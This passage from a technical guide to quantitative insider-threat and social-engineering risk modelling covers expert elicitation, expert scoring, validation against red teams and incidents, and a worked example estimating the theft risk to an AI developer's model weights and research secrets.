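Other nuclear studies also had to borrow data or work with poor records. Heineke and Associates' *Insider threat to secure facilities* drew conclusions about the nuclear industry from bank fraud, computer crime and thefts from drug manufacturers. *Insider adversary study for the Office of Safeguards and Security* used the Department of Energy's own records from 1965 to 1982, and warned that their quality and completeness were limited because offices kept files differently and for different periods.

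### Why the data are weak for espionage

All these sources mainly cover people who stole money or goods, or who ended up in court. The 2019 count includes only US cases with public information, mostly from federal criminal courts, and omits settled or dismissed cases. A company that discovers a spy may prefer to fire him quietly, and a government may prefer not to reveal what it knows.

The closest match is a study by Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013), in *Spotlight On*, of 29 thefts of intellectual property from US organisations for the benefit of a foreign company or government. They classed 19 of the thieves, or 66%, as "ambitious leaders", a profile of insiders who recruit others to steal for some larger purpose. That is almost six times CERT's 11.5%, but it doesn't measure how many thieves had accomplices, because an insider can fit the profile even if the researchers identified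 no one he recruited. In six cases, foreign organisations made the first contact and supplied money or technical help. In four of the 21 cases where the researchers knew what access the insider had, he had no authorised access to the computer systems and got the material by bribing colleagues, stealing their logins or deceiving them.

Even this collection leaves out classified and export-controlled information, which a foreign intelligence service would want most. It also leaves out every spy who was never caught. Robert Hanssen, who spied on the FBI for Russia, could search the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. An intelligence service could recruit a requester and an approver separately and tell neither about the other, which would leave investigators little evidence linking them.

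For espionage, β could plausibly be from about 0.05 to more than 0.5. With an individual rate of 0.001, the probability that two named people are both hostile is from about 5 to more than 50 in 100,000. The 5 in 100,000 for a deceived approver is at the bottom of that range, but it is the part of the estimate that a company can measure and reduce.

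## Asking experts for missing probabilities and testing the finished model

No dataset gives the probability that a particular administrator will accept a bribe, or that two colleagues will turn hostile together. The modeller has to get probabilities like these from experts, using a formal procedure called expert elicitation that gives each probability with a stated uncertainty. The modeller can later test parts of the finished graph against real events.

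Elicitation takes time, so it should start with the steps that no experiment can measure. A company can count clicks on test messages and submit false requests to its approvers, but it cannot bribe its own staff to see how many accept. Experts are therefore needed most for the attempt probabilities of insiders and the shared causes behind collusion. Phone calls with a prepared story, and strangers who turn up at the office, come next. A company could test these, but few have done so enough times to know how often they succeed.

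Some probabilities are not worth asking experts about. If a step is already estimated to succeed with probability 0.85, revising that estimate can raise the probability of the whole attack by a factor of at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18. An insider who has permission to copy a file is almost certain to succeed if he tries, so it is more useful to ask experts how likely he is to try.

### Defining the event

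"How likely is a rogue insider?" has no single answer, because it leaves out who, what and over how long. An expert can answer a question about a count of people or attempts, with the conditions spelled out:

| Human step | Question for the expert |
|---|---|
| Phone call to the help desk | A stranger knows an employee's name and staff number and asks for a password reset. Of 100 such calls, how many end in a reset? |
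| Insider acting alone | Of 10,000 people with this access, each observed for one year, how many deliberately copy the records for their own use? |
| Bribery | Of 100 administrators offered a year's salary for one export, how many agree within a month? |
| Recruited approver | An administrator is already working for an outsider. In how many cases out of 100 is her usual approver working for him too? |

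The last question takes the first administrator's disloyalty as given, because the approval node needs that conditional probability.

Experts can seem to disagree about facts when a question is poorly worded. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated a study of a ransomware attack with language models in place of the human experts. On one quantity, the models' answers differed systematically from the humans'. The written reasons showed that the question didn't make clear which conditions to assume. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording and asked again, the estimates became consistent.

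### Asking for a range

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The IDEA method (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) counters this by having each expert give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. If an expert is only 60% confident in her range, the modeller knows to widen it.

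An expert's best guess is usually the most likely value, which can be well below the average. Suppose an expert thinks that attackers most likely phone the administrator three times a year, but could phone as few as one or as many as 20 times. The commonly used PERT distribution has an average of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6, which here is (1 + 12 + 20)/6 = 5.5. If each call works with probability 0.1, a rate of three calls a year gives a 0.26 chance that at least one works. Averaging that chance over the whole distribution gives about 0.40.

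Experts should answer alone first, so that nobody copies the most senior person. They then see each other's answers and reasons, discuss them, and answer again. This follows the Delphi method, which the research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds practice questions and forecasters who press the experts on their reasons. It also keeps the same people for the whole model, because thinking about one step often helps with the next.

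Delphi panels are slow. According to Lorenz and Fritz, three rounds take three to four months, and a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. A company with 20 missing numbers might settle for five people and two rounds. The panel should include someone from personnel and someone who has investigated fraud, since a network engineer has no special knowledge of which employees are likely to take bribes.

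### Scoring the experts

Roger Cooke's "classical model" tests experts on questions whose answers the modeller already knows. For each question the expert gives three values: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. If she judges her own uncertainty well, over many questions about 5% of the true answers will fall below her low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

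Call these expected shares p and the shares that actually occur s. The mismatch is

I = Σ s × ln(s/p)

summed over the four intervals. With N questions, 2N × I follows roughly a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is well calibrated. Her calibration score is the probability that such an expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. Here are two experts who each answered ten questions:

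| | Below the range | Lower part | Upper part | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.014 |

Expert B's ranges missed the truth five times out of ten. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert who always answers "between 0 and 1" is never wrong but provides no information. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by this second score, and it drops to zero if calibration falls below a chosen threshold. If B gets 1.8 on the second score and A gets 1.0, B's weight is still only about 4% of the total. If A's average estimate for the phone call is 0.13 and B's is 0.25, the combined estimate is 0.13, whereas equal weights would give 0.19.

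The questions with known answers have to resemble those with unknown answers. For attack steps that depend on people, a company can take the known answers from its own unpublished records, such as the share of the finance department that clicked the link in last spring's phishing test or the number of access badges reported lost in a year. An expert who answers these questions well may still estimate the probability of bribery badly, and hardly anyone has records to test that. With only ten questions, luck can also affect how well an expert does.

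### Combining the answers and recording the reasons

Averaging the probability of each step across the experts and then multiplying the averages loses information. Suppose one expert gives 0.1 for each of two steps and another gives 0.5 for each. Averaging first gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the path. Calculating the path separately for each expert gives 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The second method is right if the experts differ because one believes that staff are easier to deceive, since that belief affects both steps.

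The modeller should record each expert's reasons and what evidence would change the answer. It also helps to grade the evidence behind each number. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, calls evidence strong when several independent studies agree and others can check their methods, moderate when it depends on context, expert input or a single site, and limited when it comes from one study or a very different population. By this standard, an elicited number or a click rate from one hospital is moderate at best.

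### A panel of nine experts and a panel of language models

The most detailed recent attempt to fill a cyber risk model this way is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). To estimate how much AI helps attackers, it models nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who sends phishing emails to a state that steals weapons designs. It calculates the risk in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt works, and the damage.

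The probability that an attempt works is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which are taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. Murray and colleagues ask for the probability of each step given that the previous one worked. They first set values for attackers without AI, using published data and an expert's review. The panel then estimates how each value would change if the attackers had an AI able to solve a given test problem in hacking. A Bayesian network holds the results, and random sampling from each expert's range gives a distribution for the yearly damage. Unlike a full Bayesian attack graph, this network cannot work backwards from evidence, because each step depends only on the one before it and on the AI's ability.

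Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts assessed one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, in two rounds with a discussion in between. In each round, every expert gave 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered for all nine scenarios in the role of five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer.

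On the shared scenario, the model's probabilities differed from the humans' by no more than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

The panels' agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because both started from the same values without AI. Those values were already between 0.5 and 0.8 for most of the steps in question, which left little room to disagree. Experts have no such starting value for the annual chance that an employee turns hostile. Two experts could honestly answer 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, so elicited insider rates will probably vary widely, as the quantities did.

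#### What the study offers for human steps

The nine experts did not separately estimate the chance of deceiving an employee, because their scenario starts with a flaw in a public web application. Social engineering came up when they discussed lateral movement, where an intruder spreads from one machine to others. The experts noted that an intruder could do this by exploiting software or by deceiving staff, and that AI might help with deception long before it helps with exploiting software. They found it hard to average over the two methods, and their estimates varied widely. Splitting the step into a technical node and a human one would have given each expert two easier questions.

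One step, whether the victim pays, depended on a person's decision. The probability of payment without AI was about 30%, and the experts disagreed more about AI's effect on it than on most other probabilities. Some expected AI to make the demands more persuasive, while others thought that company policy and professional negotiators determine the outcome.

Only the language model estimated AI's effect in the phishing scenarios. It estimated that current AI increases risk most in the amateur phishing scenario, out of nine scenarios, citing personalised emails and research on targets. It based this estimate on an AI's score at hacking puzzles. Neither of the two sets of test problems measures deception, which Murray and colleagues list as a limitation.

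#### Can language models replace the experts?

Lorenz and Fritz tested panels of language models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other systems' results. The two strongest models erred by about 5 to 6 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers also hid the names of the systems and the benchmark. The panels' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

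These tests concern how well AI systems solve puzzles, so doing well on them is little evidence of being able to estimate how often a help desk resets a stranger's password. A modeller could run a similar test on people by hiding the click rate from one of the company's past phishing tests and asking the panel to predict it from the results of the others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats calibration against known answers as an unsolved problem. It also notes that groups of human experts differ from each other, so agreement with one group is a weak test. For now, a language model is most useful for drafting questions and finding arguments that the human panel missed.

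### Comparing a model with professional opinion

Once every node has a probability, the modeller can ask security professionals whether the results look sensible. The developers of CySeMoL, the modelling tool with built-in relations between attacks and defences, did this with a form of Turing test. Experts judged assessments of the same systems, some from the tool and some from security professionals, without knowing which were which. The developers reported that CySeMoL's assessments were about as reasonable as a professional's. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* describes the same kind of test for CySeMoL's successor, using a model based on a real industrial control system.

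This is good evidence that the tool makes no glaring mistakes, but the judges would not notice a wrong assumption in the tool if they held it too. CySeMoL's attacks include social engineering, but judging a whole assessment does not test those steps separately. Security professionals also see few cases of bribery, so their approval is weaker evidence for an insider node than for a firewall.

### Comparing a model with events

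A red team is a group that attacks an organisation with its permission, using the methods of a real intruder. Its results are most informative when they are recorded for each step of the attack. Suppose the graph assigns a success probability of 0.1 to a call to the help desk, and the red team gets a password reset in six of 20 calls. If 0.1 were right, six or more successes would occur only about 1% of the time. If the experts' uncertainty about the 0.1 is described by a Beta(1,9) distribution, updating it with six successes and 14 failures gives Beta(7,23), which has a mean of 0.23.

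The modeller learns much less from the outcome of a whole exercise. If the red team reaches the database once, that result is four times as likely under a model that predicted 0.4 as under one that predicted 0.1, but it does not show which step the weaker model got wrong.

Red teams also differ from real attackers in that they don't risk arrest, which makes them bolder when phoning employees or entering buildings. They usually have a few weeks, while a state may have years, and they can't threaten anyone's family. A red team can start from an employee's account to test how far an insider would get, but this doesn't show how many employees would attempt an attack.

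Comparing the graph with past incidents tests the attempt and success probabilities together. If the graph gives a 0.3 chance of a theft each year, the probability of ten years without one is 0.7^10, or about 0.03. If the company has in fact recorded no thefts in ten years, the 0.3 is probably too high. Unnoticed thefts weaken this test, as they did for the clean insider record. If the company notices only half of them, the probability of ten years with no recorded theft rises to 0.85^10, or about 0.20.

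#### Do the numbers add up over a year?

Murray and colleagues checked their ransomware scenario, before adding AI, against the criminals' income. In the scenario, each group of ten attacks 200 companies a year and succeeds 6.4% of the time. A successful attack brings in $165,000 on average, including cases where the victim refuses to pay, so each group makes $2.1 million a year. For the roughly 3,000 people they think work in this business, the total is about $600 million. The analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024.

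A success rate of 64% would have implied $6 billion, so the check would have revealed an error of that size. It would miss errors that cancel out, such as double the true number of attempts combined with half the true success rate.

#### Removing nodes and varying numbers

The next two tests need only the graph. In the first, the modeller removes each route in turn to see how much of the total probability depends on it. In the second, the modeller sets each probability to the lowest and highest values in its range while keeping the others fixed. Here are four routes to a company's customer records, with invented annual probabilities that already include the chance of an attempt. The total is 0.124 if the routes are independent.

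| Route | Estimate | Range | Total without the route | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.088 | 0.106 | 0.161 |
| Phishing | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.078 | 0.097 | 0.170 |
| Call to the help desk | 0.03 | 0.003 to 0.20 | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.278 |
| Insider | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.160 |

Removing phishing lowers the total most, so a company with money for one more defence might start there. The call to the help desk is the largest source of uncertainty, so the company should test the help desk if it has money for one more measurement.

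Numbers that depend on the same thing should vary together. If employees who fall for emails also fall for calls, the probabilities for both routes may be at the high end at once, and the total is then 0.32. Murray and colleagues used a more general measure, Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the whole distribution of the result shifts when one factor becomes known. They found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would still have left the total uncertain.

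### Symptoms of common mistakes

When the total probability of a successful attack is close to 1, the modeller should check whether the paths share a first step before trusting it. Under noisy-OR, thirty paths that each work with probability 0.1 give a total of 1 − 0.9^30, or 0.96. But if all thirty begin with the same stolen login, which the attacker obtains with probability 0.1, and every path succeeds once the attacker has it, the correct total is 0.1.

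If doubling one guessed input nearly doubles the total risk, the rest of the graph adds little, however many nodes it has. This often happens with insiders, because their risk is roughly the probability that they attempt an attack. The modeller should then report that input and its range alongside the total.

If the model predicts far fewer small incidents than the logs show, someone may have entered a per-message probability as an annual one. Suppose each phishing message has a 0.02 probability of yielding a login, and each of 500 employees receives 20 messages a year. The company should expect about 200 stolen logins a year. Entering 0.02 as each employee's annual probability would predict only 10. Comparing that prediction with help desk records of 180 stolen passwords reset in a year would reveal the mistake. Applying an annual probability to every message would instead make the model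 predict too many incidents.

In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to lower the total risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to ranges narrower than the original ones. Narrowing a range can lower the average even if the most likely value stays the same. In the phone example, a most likely value of three calls a year and a range of 1 to 20 gave an average of 5.5. If a new estimate keeps three as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 2 and 4, the average drops by 45%, to 3.

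### The objection of false precision

Critics of such models object that calculating with guesses does not produce knowledge, and that a figure like 0.124 looks like a measurement. This is a fair complaint about how people use the results. Analysts' estimates tend to reach the board without their ranges, and a precise number can lead people to stop discussing the risk too early.

Companies usually guess at the probability of insider actions without stating a number. Leaving insiders out of the graph sets that probability to zero, and a rating of "medium" may mean 1% to one manager and 30% to another. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, while verbal ratings do not. They recommend using their own figures for comparisons, such as which risk to address first, rather than directly in decisions.

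But a comparison can be uncertain too. If the ranges in the table are 90% ranges of lognormal distributions, phishing is a bigger risk than the call to the help desk in only about two thirds of random draws, and a bigger risk than the insider in about nine tenths. Only the ranking of phishing above the insider is reasonably safe.

A modeller who has no basis for estimating how often anyone attacks can defend only a ranking of the routes. If all routes begin with the same outside group, doubling its chance of attacking roughly doubles each route's probability and leaves their order unchanged. An insider's attempt rate is separate, so the insider's place in the ranking is unknown until someone estimates that rate. Some routes can be ranked without numbers. For example, a route that requires a stolen password and a code from the owner's phone cannot be more probable than one that requires only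 the password, if everything else is equal.

To decide whether to hold the records at all, the company needs an actual probability. If the board accepts no more than a 20% chance of theft a year, the example gives no clear answer, because the estimate for the help desk call alone can move the total from 10% to 28%. Twenty test calls would narrow the range for the call's success probability, leaving the experts to estimate only how many real calls to expect.

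## A worked example: human paths to an AI developer's model weights and research secrets

A rival company or a foreign state would especially like to steal two of an AI developer's assets, its model weights and its research secrets. The weights are a file so large that copying it out can take days. The research secrets, also called algorithmic insights, are the techniques the developer uses to improve its models, and some of them can be explained in a short conversation. The example below gives a risk more than 200 times higher for the secrets than for the weights, assuming the same rate of hostile insiders for both.

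### What the RAND reports list

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, lists methods an attacker could use to steal a leading model's weights. RAND included a method if it found evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for unpublished cases. RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats.

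*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on research secrets, lists 44 methods, of which 38 come from the weights report and six are new. The additions reflect how easily people can pass on an idea. They include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance from inside or outside a building, and drawing secrets out of a researcher in conversation.

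Seven of the 44 methods fall under "human intelligence", meaning attacks that work by influencing people. The right-hand column shows where each would enter an attack graph:

| Method | How it works | Place in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | The attacker pays or persuades an employee, or finds one with a grievance or a cause | Arrow from the outsider to the insider node |
| Extortion | The attacker threatens an employee, often after luring her into a small offence | Arrow from the outsider to the insider node |
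| Seduction | An agent starts a long relationship with an employee | Arrow from the outsider to the insider node, or to a deceived employee |
| Candidate placement | The attacker trains his own agent to get hired | Insider node, with a probability for each new employee |
| Organisational leverage | An investor or donor gains power over the company and then demands access | Arrow to the managers who grant access |
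| Former employees | People leave with knowledge in their heads or files | Separate node, mainly for secrets |
| Elicitation | Someone draws out a secret in a friendly conversation | Separate node, mainly for secrets |

Phishing and deceptive phone calls are in another category, theft of credentials, and belong at the entry to the network.

#### How the experts rated them

The ratings come from a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts, ten in San Francisco and ten remote. For each method, the experts judged whether attackers at five levels of resources could carry it out. The lowest level is one person with a few days and up to $1,000. The highest is a state operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The experts answered on a two-way scale, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to scores from 1 to 5.

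The experts rated both human intelligence and exploiting weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures as highly feasible at every level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give social engineering, exposed credentials and former employees as examples of methods that even the amateur could use. Their examples do not include bribery or extortion, and $1,000 would be a small bribe.

A high score means that many experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it usually works. All 20 experts could have called an attack feasible even if it succeeds only one time in twenty. The ratings are therefore a good reason to add a node to the graph, but they don't provide the values for its conditional probability table. Only three of the 20 experts had a background in human intelligence. For the 2024 scores, RAND showed experts its tentative scores and asked for corrections. Most of the experts commented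 on only a minority of the methods, so the final scores may have stayed close to RAND's first draft.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and had authorised access to confidential material on the chips and software Google uses to train AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he copied files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded them to his own computer. He had meanwhile founded an AI company in China.

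In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

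Because the verdict changed, a count of economic espionage convictions would have included Ding in January but not in August, although accounts of which files he took stayed the same. A modeller who wants a base rate for theft of AI secrets should count all thefts, regardless of motive.

The case is also evidence about the success probability of copying files unnoticed. The uploads went on for almost a year, even though the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A more careful thief should be able to continue for at least as long, but one case isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

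Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury still convicted him, but the claim, if true, matters to a modeller because insider risk grows with the number of people who have access.

Prosecutors also said that Ding had an intern use his identity card so that he appeared to be at his office while he was in China. The intern may not have known about any theft, much like a deceived approver. Because someone else can use a card, card records are imperfect evidence of where its owner is, and a node for them needs its own error rate.

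Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Ding's 2025 indictment as an example of the risk from former employees. In a graph, the theft belongs in the node for current employees, because Ding still worked there when he copied the material. Stricter checks on departing staff might have caught the final download, which came seven months after the last upload.

Besides chip designs, Ding took details of the software that lets thousands of chips work together to train and run AI models. RAND's definition of algorithmic insights excludes computing power but includes techniques for running models more efficiently, so some of what he took about the software may count. The reported trade secrets did not include model weights. Even fewer cases involving weights are on record, and RAND counts one, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked.

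### A one-year network for the weights

The following network estimates the chance that someone steals a developer's weights within a year. Its probabilities are illustrative, and if a step requires someone to attempt it, its probability includes the chance that they try.

An outsider gets into the company's systems through a software exploit with probability 0.10, or by deceiving an employee with probability 0.25. Combining the two with a noisy-OR, he gets in with probability 1 − 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.325. From an ordinary account, he has a 0.10 chance of reaching a login that can read the weights. Exporting the weights needs a second person's approval, which he obtains with probability 0.05. He then copies the file out unnoticed with probability 0.3.

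Twenty employees have a login that can read the weights. If each turns hostile at the rate used earlier for a lone insider, 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999^20 = 0.0198. An insider knows the approvers and what a normal request looks like, so the example uses a 0.10 chance that her request is approved, which is within the range of 0.07 to 0.16 calculated earlier for a dishonest administrator.

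| Step | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Gets into the systems, or turns hostile | 0.325 | 0.0198 |
| Has a login that can read the weights | 0.10 | 1 |
| Gets the second approval | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Copies the weights out unnoticed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Whole route** | **0.0005** | **0.0006** |

The two routes together give an annual theft probability of about 0.0011, or roughly one theft in 900 years. If the company learned that a thief had copied its weights, the probability that an insider was responsible would be 0.0006/0.0011, or about 0.55.

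Leaving people out changes both figures:

| Graph includes | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Software exploits at entry only | 0.00015 |
| Exploits and deceived staff | 0.0005 |
| Exploits and insiders | 0.0007 |
| Exploits, deceived staff and insiders | 0.0011 |

The graph in which exploits are the only way in gives about a seventh of the full risk. It would also assign zero probability to an insider being responsible for a known theft. It is still not purely technical, because it includes an approver whom the attacker might deceive. If the graph modelled the approval as unbeatable, the calculated risk would be zero.

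#### Where the inputs come from

The 0.25 for deception depends on how many passwords attackers steal. In the Google study mentioned earlier, second factors and similar checks failed against 24% of targeted attacks. At that rate, 0.25 corresponds to determined attackers trying about 1.2 stolen passwords a year. For a company where they try ten a year, the value would be 0.91.

The larger figure raises the probability of the outsider's route from 0.0005 to 0.0014. Even an outsider who always got in would succeed with probability 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0015. Because the later steps keep the probability this low, their values deserve more attention than the exact rate of phishing.

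The size of the file affects the last step. RAND assumes that leading models take up terabytes and will keep growing, which makes theft easier to notice or prevent. Copying two terabytes at ten megabytes a second takes about 2.3 days. If the company has a 40% chance of noticing the transfer on any given day, the chance that it misses the whole transfer is 0.6^2.3, or about 0.3. Limiting every connection to a tenth of that speed would stretch the copying to 23 days, and the company would almost certainly notice it if a slow transfer is as conspicuous each day as a fast one. A slow transfer hidden in ordinary traffic would be harder to detect.

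#### Three ways in which 0.0011 could be too low

The 0.05 probability of approval covers the whole year, but an outsider with the right login may be able to keep asking. If he made ten requests, the chance of approval would be 0.40, as calculated earlier, and his route would have a probability of 0.0325 × 0.40 × 0.3, or about 0.004, eight times the original figure.

The calculation also treats all 20 insiders as bound by the approval rule. Suppose three of them run the system that enforces it and can switch it off. These three would contribute 0.003 × 0.3 = 0.0009 a year, compared with about 0.0005 for the other 17. The total for the insider route would rise from 0.0006 to 0.0014 a year, so the three administrators should have their own node.

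The steps may also share a common cause. Suppose that in one year out of twenty, a leading state makes the weights a priority. In such a year, every step becomes easier at once. The table lowers the probabilities for other years so that each step keeps the same average as before:

| Step | Ordinary year | Year of a priority operation |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider gets in | 0.29 | 0.9 |
| Reaches a login that can read the weights | 0.08 | 0.5 |
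| Gets the second approval | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Copies the weights out unnoticed | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| **Whole route** | **0.0002** | **0.081** |

Averaged over both kinds of year, the outsider's route has a probability of about 0.0043, nearly nine times the 0.0005 given by multiplying the averages. Almost all of that probability comes from the rare year in which a state takes an interest in the company. The same state would probably also try to recruit employees, so the node for the state's decision needs an arrow to the insider node too. A company that expects such an operation should therefore ask experts how likely one is before refining the figures for an ordinary year.

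### The same calculation for research secrets

Many more people need to know how a model works than need to read its weights. According to RAND, researchers look for improvements to a model's design and engineers make it run efficiently, and an engineer can memorize the design and leave with it. The weights report recommends keeping the weights only on servers, never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it may be impossible to isolate insights in this way.

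Suppose 300 people know the important secrets. At the same rate of 1 in 1,000, at least one turns hostile in a year with probability 1 − 0.999^300, or about 0.26. There is no large file to move and no approver to persuade, so an insider who tries will almost certainly succeed. The risk is about 240 times the 0.0011 for the weights. The larger number of people accounts for a factor of about 13, and the lack of obstacles for most of the rest.

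The 0.26 is based on a pessimistic insider rate, the upper limit from the clean ten-year record. The average estimate from the same record gives about 0.09 for 300 people. It also lowers the risk to the weights from 0.0011 to about 0.0007, so the secrets remain by far the easier target.

A person may be able to remember a new training trick and convey it in a short description, but a thief has to copy an entire training system, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. If the probability of copying the code out unnoticed is 0.3, the annual risk from the 300 people falls from 0.26 to about 0.09. Given how long Ding's uploads continued, 0.3 may be too low for documents and code. A modeller should therefore use separate nodes for secrets that people can remember and secrets that exist only as files.

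#### Leaks without a hostile employee

Secrets can also leak through people who mean no harm. Workshop participants were particularly worried about employees who say too much in casual conversations, at conferences or at social events. Suppose an intelligence service approaches 30 researchers a year, and each has a 0.01 probability of giving away something important. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 0.26, the same as the insider risk. The probability that at least one of the two happens is 0.45.

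People who change jobs may be a larger source. Suppose 30 of the 300 leave each year, and one in 50 of them takes a valuable secret to the next employer. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 0.45. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise that what they know is a secret, so this node does not measure disloyalty.

The standard assumption that an attacker never loses what he has gained fits this asset unusually well, because a company can't make a competitor forget a technique the way it can cancel a stolen password. The secret loses its value only when others discover it independently or a better technique replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. For a secret that will be valuable for only weeks, the modeller should calculate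 the risk over that period. The one-year risk of 0.26, for example, becomes about 0.023 over four weeks.

#### Probability and damage

The secrets are more likely to be stolen, but the risk also depends on how much damage each theft would do. Someone who steals the weights can run the model immediately. A stolen technique is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but they can use it in every later model. If we count only hostile insiders for the secrets, stealing the weights would have to do about 240 times as much damage as stealing the secrets for the two risks to be equal. Neither RAND report estimates this ratio of damage for particular thefts.

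### Which defences help

To compare defences, we also need the outsider's route to the secrets. Suppose that an outsider who gets into any account, which happens with probability 0.325, finds important secrets in it with probability 0.3. This adds a route with probability 0.10, and the total risk to the secrets rises from 0.26 to 0.33. The table leaves out casual leaks and former employees, and halves one input at a time:

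| Change | Weights | Research secrets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0011 | 0.33 |
| Halve the number of people with access | 0.0008 | 0.22 |
| Halve the chance that deception lets an outsider in | 0.0009 | 0.31 |
| Halve the chance of a wrong approval | 0.0005 | 0.33 |

Stricter approval is the best of the three for protecting the weights because every route to them passes through it, but it does nothing for secrets that people remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include two-person access to the most sensitive insights in their fourth of five security levels. This can protect a document, but not what an employee remembers from reading it.

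Stronger logins, such as hardware keys that a fake login page cannot copy, mainly make it harder for outsiders to get in. They reduce the total risk less than one might expect from the number of phishing attacks, because insiders account for more than half of the risk to the weights and most of the risk to the secrets. A developer that judged its defences by the number of intrusions they stopped would overestimate the benefit of stronger logins.

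Giving fewer people access lowers the risk to both assets, and the table may understate the benefit. If 10 logins can read the weights instead of 20, an outsider may also be half as likely to reach one. The total for the weights would then be 0.0005, as low as with stricter approval.

#### Dividing the secrets

Few developers could halve the number of researchers who know their techniques and still make progress. RAND's main recommendation is therefore compartmentalisation, giving each group only the secrets it needs. Suppose the company divides its secrets into ten compartments, each known to 30 of the 300 people.

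The chance that at least one of the 300 turns hostile is still 0.26, so a graph whose final node is "some secret leaks" would show no benefit. But the chance that any particular secret leaks falls from 0.26 to 1 − 0.999^30, or 0.03, and the expected number of compartments exposed in a year falls from 2.6 to 0.3. To show this benefit, the graph needs a separate final node for each compartment.

Managers who belong to every compartment weaken the arrangement. With ten such managers, the chance that at least one turns hostile is 0.01 a year, and one hostile manager could expose everything. RAND's strictest level therefore allows nobody to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is particularly hard in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields. Their experts broadly agreed that compartments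 are necessary, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the lost productivity.

Compartments can also make evidence more useful. RAND lists "canary traps", which are pieces of deliberate misinformation. A company could give each compartment a slightly different false detail in an otherwise identical document. If one version turned up at a competitor and one of the 300 had leaked it, the probability that any given person in that compartment was the leaker would rise from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30. That would be enough to direct an investigation but not to accuse anyone. An outsider who had broken into an account in that compartment would leave the same trace.

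### Do AI agents belong in the insider node?

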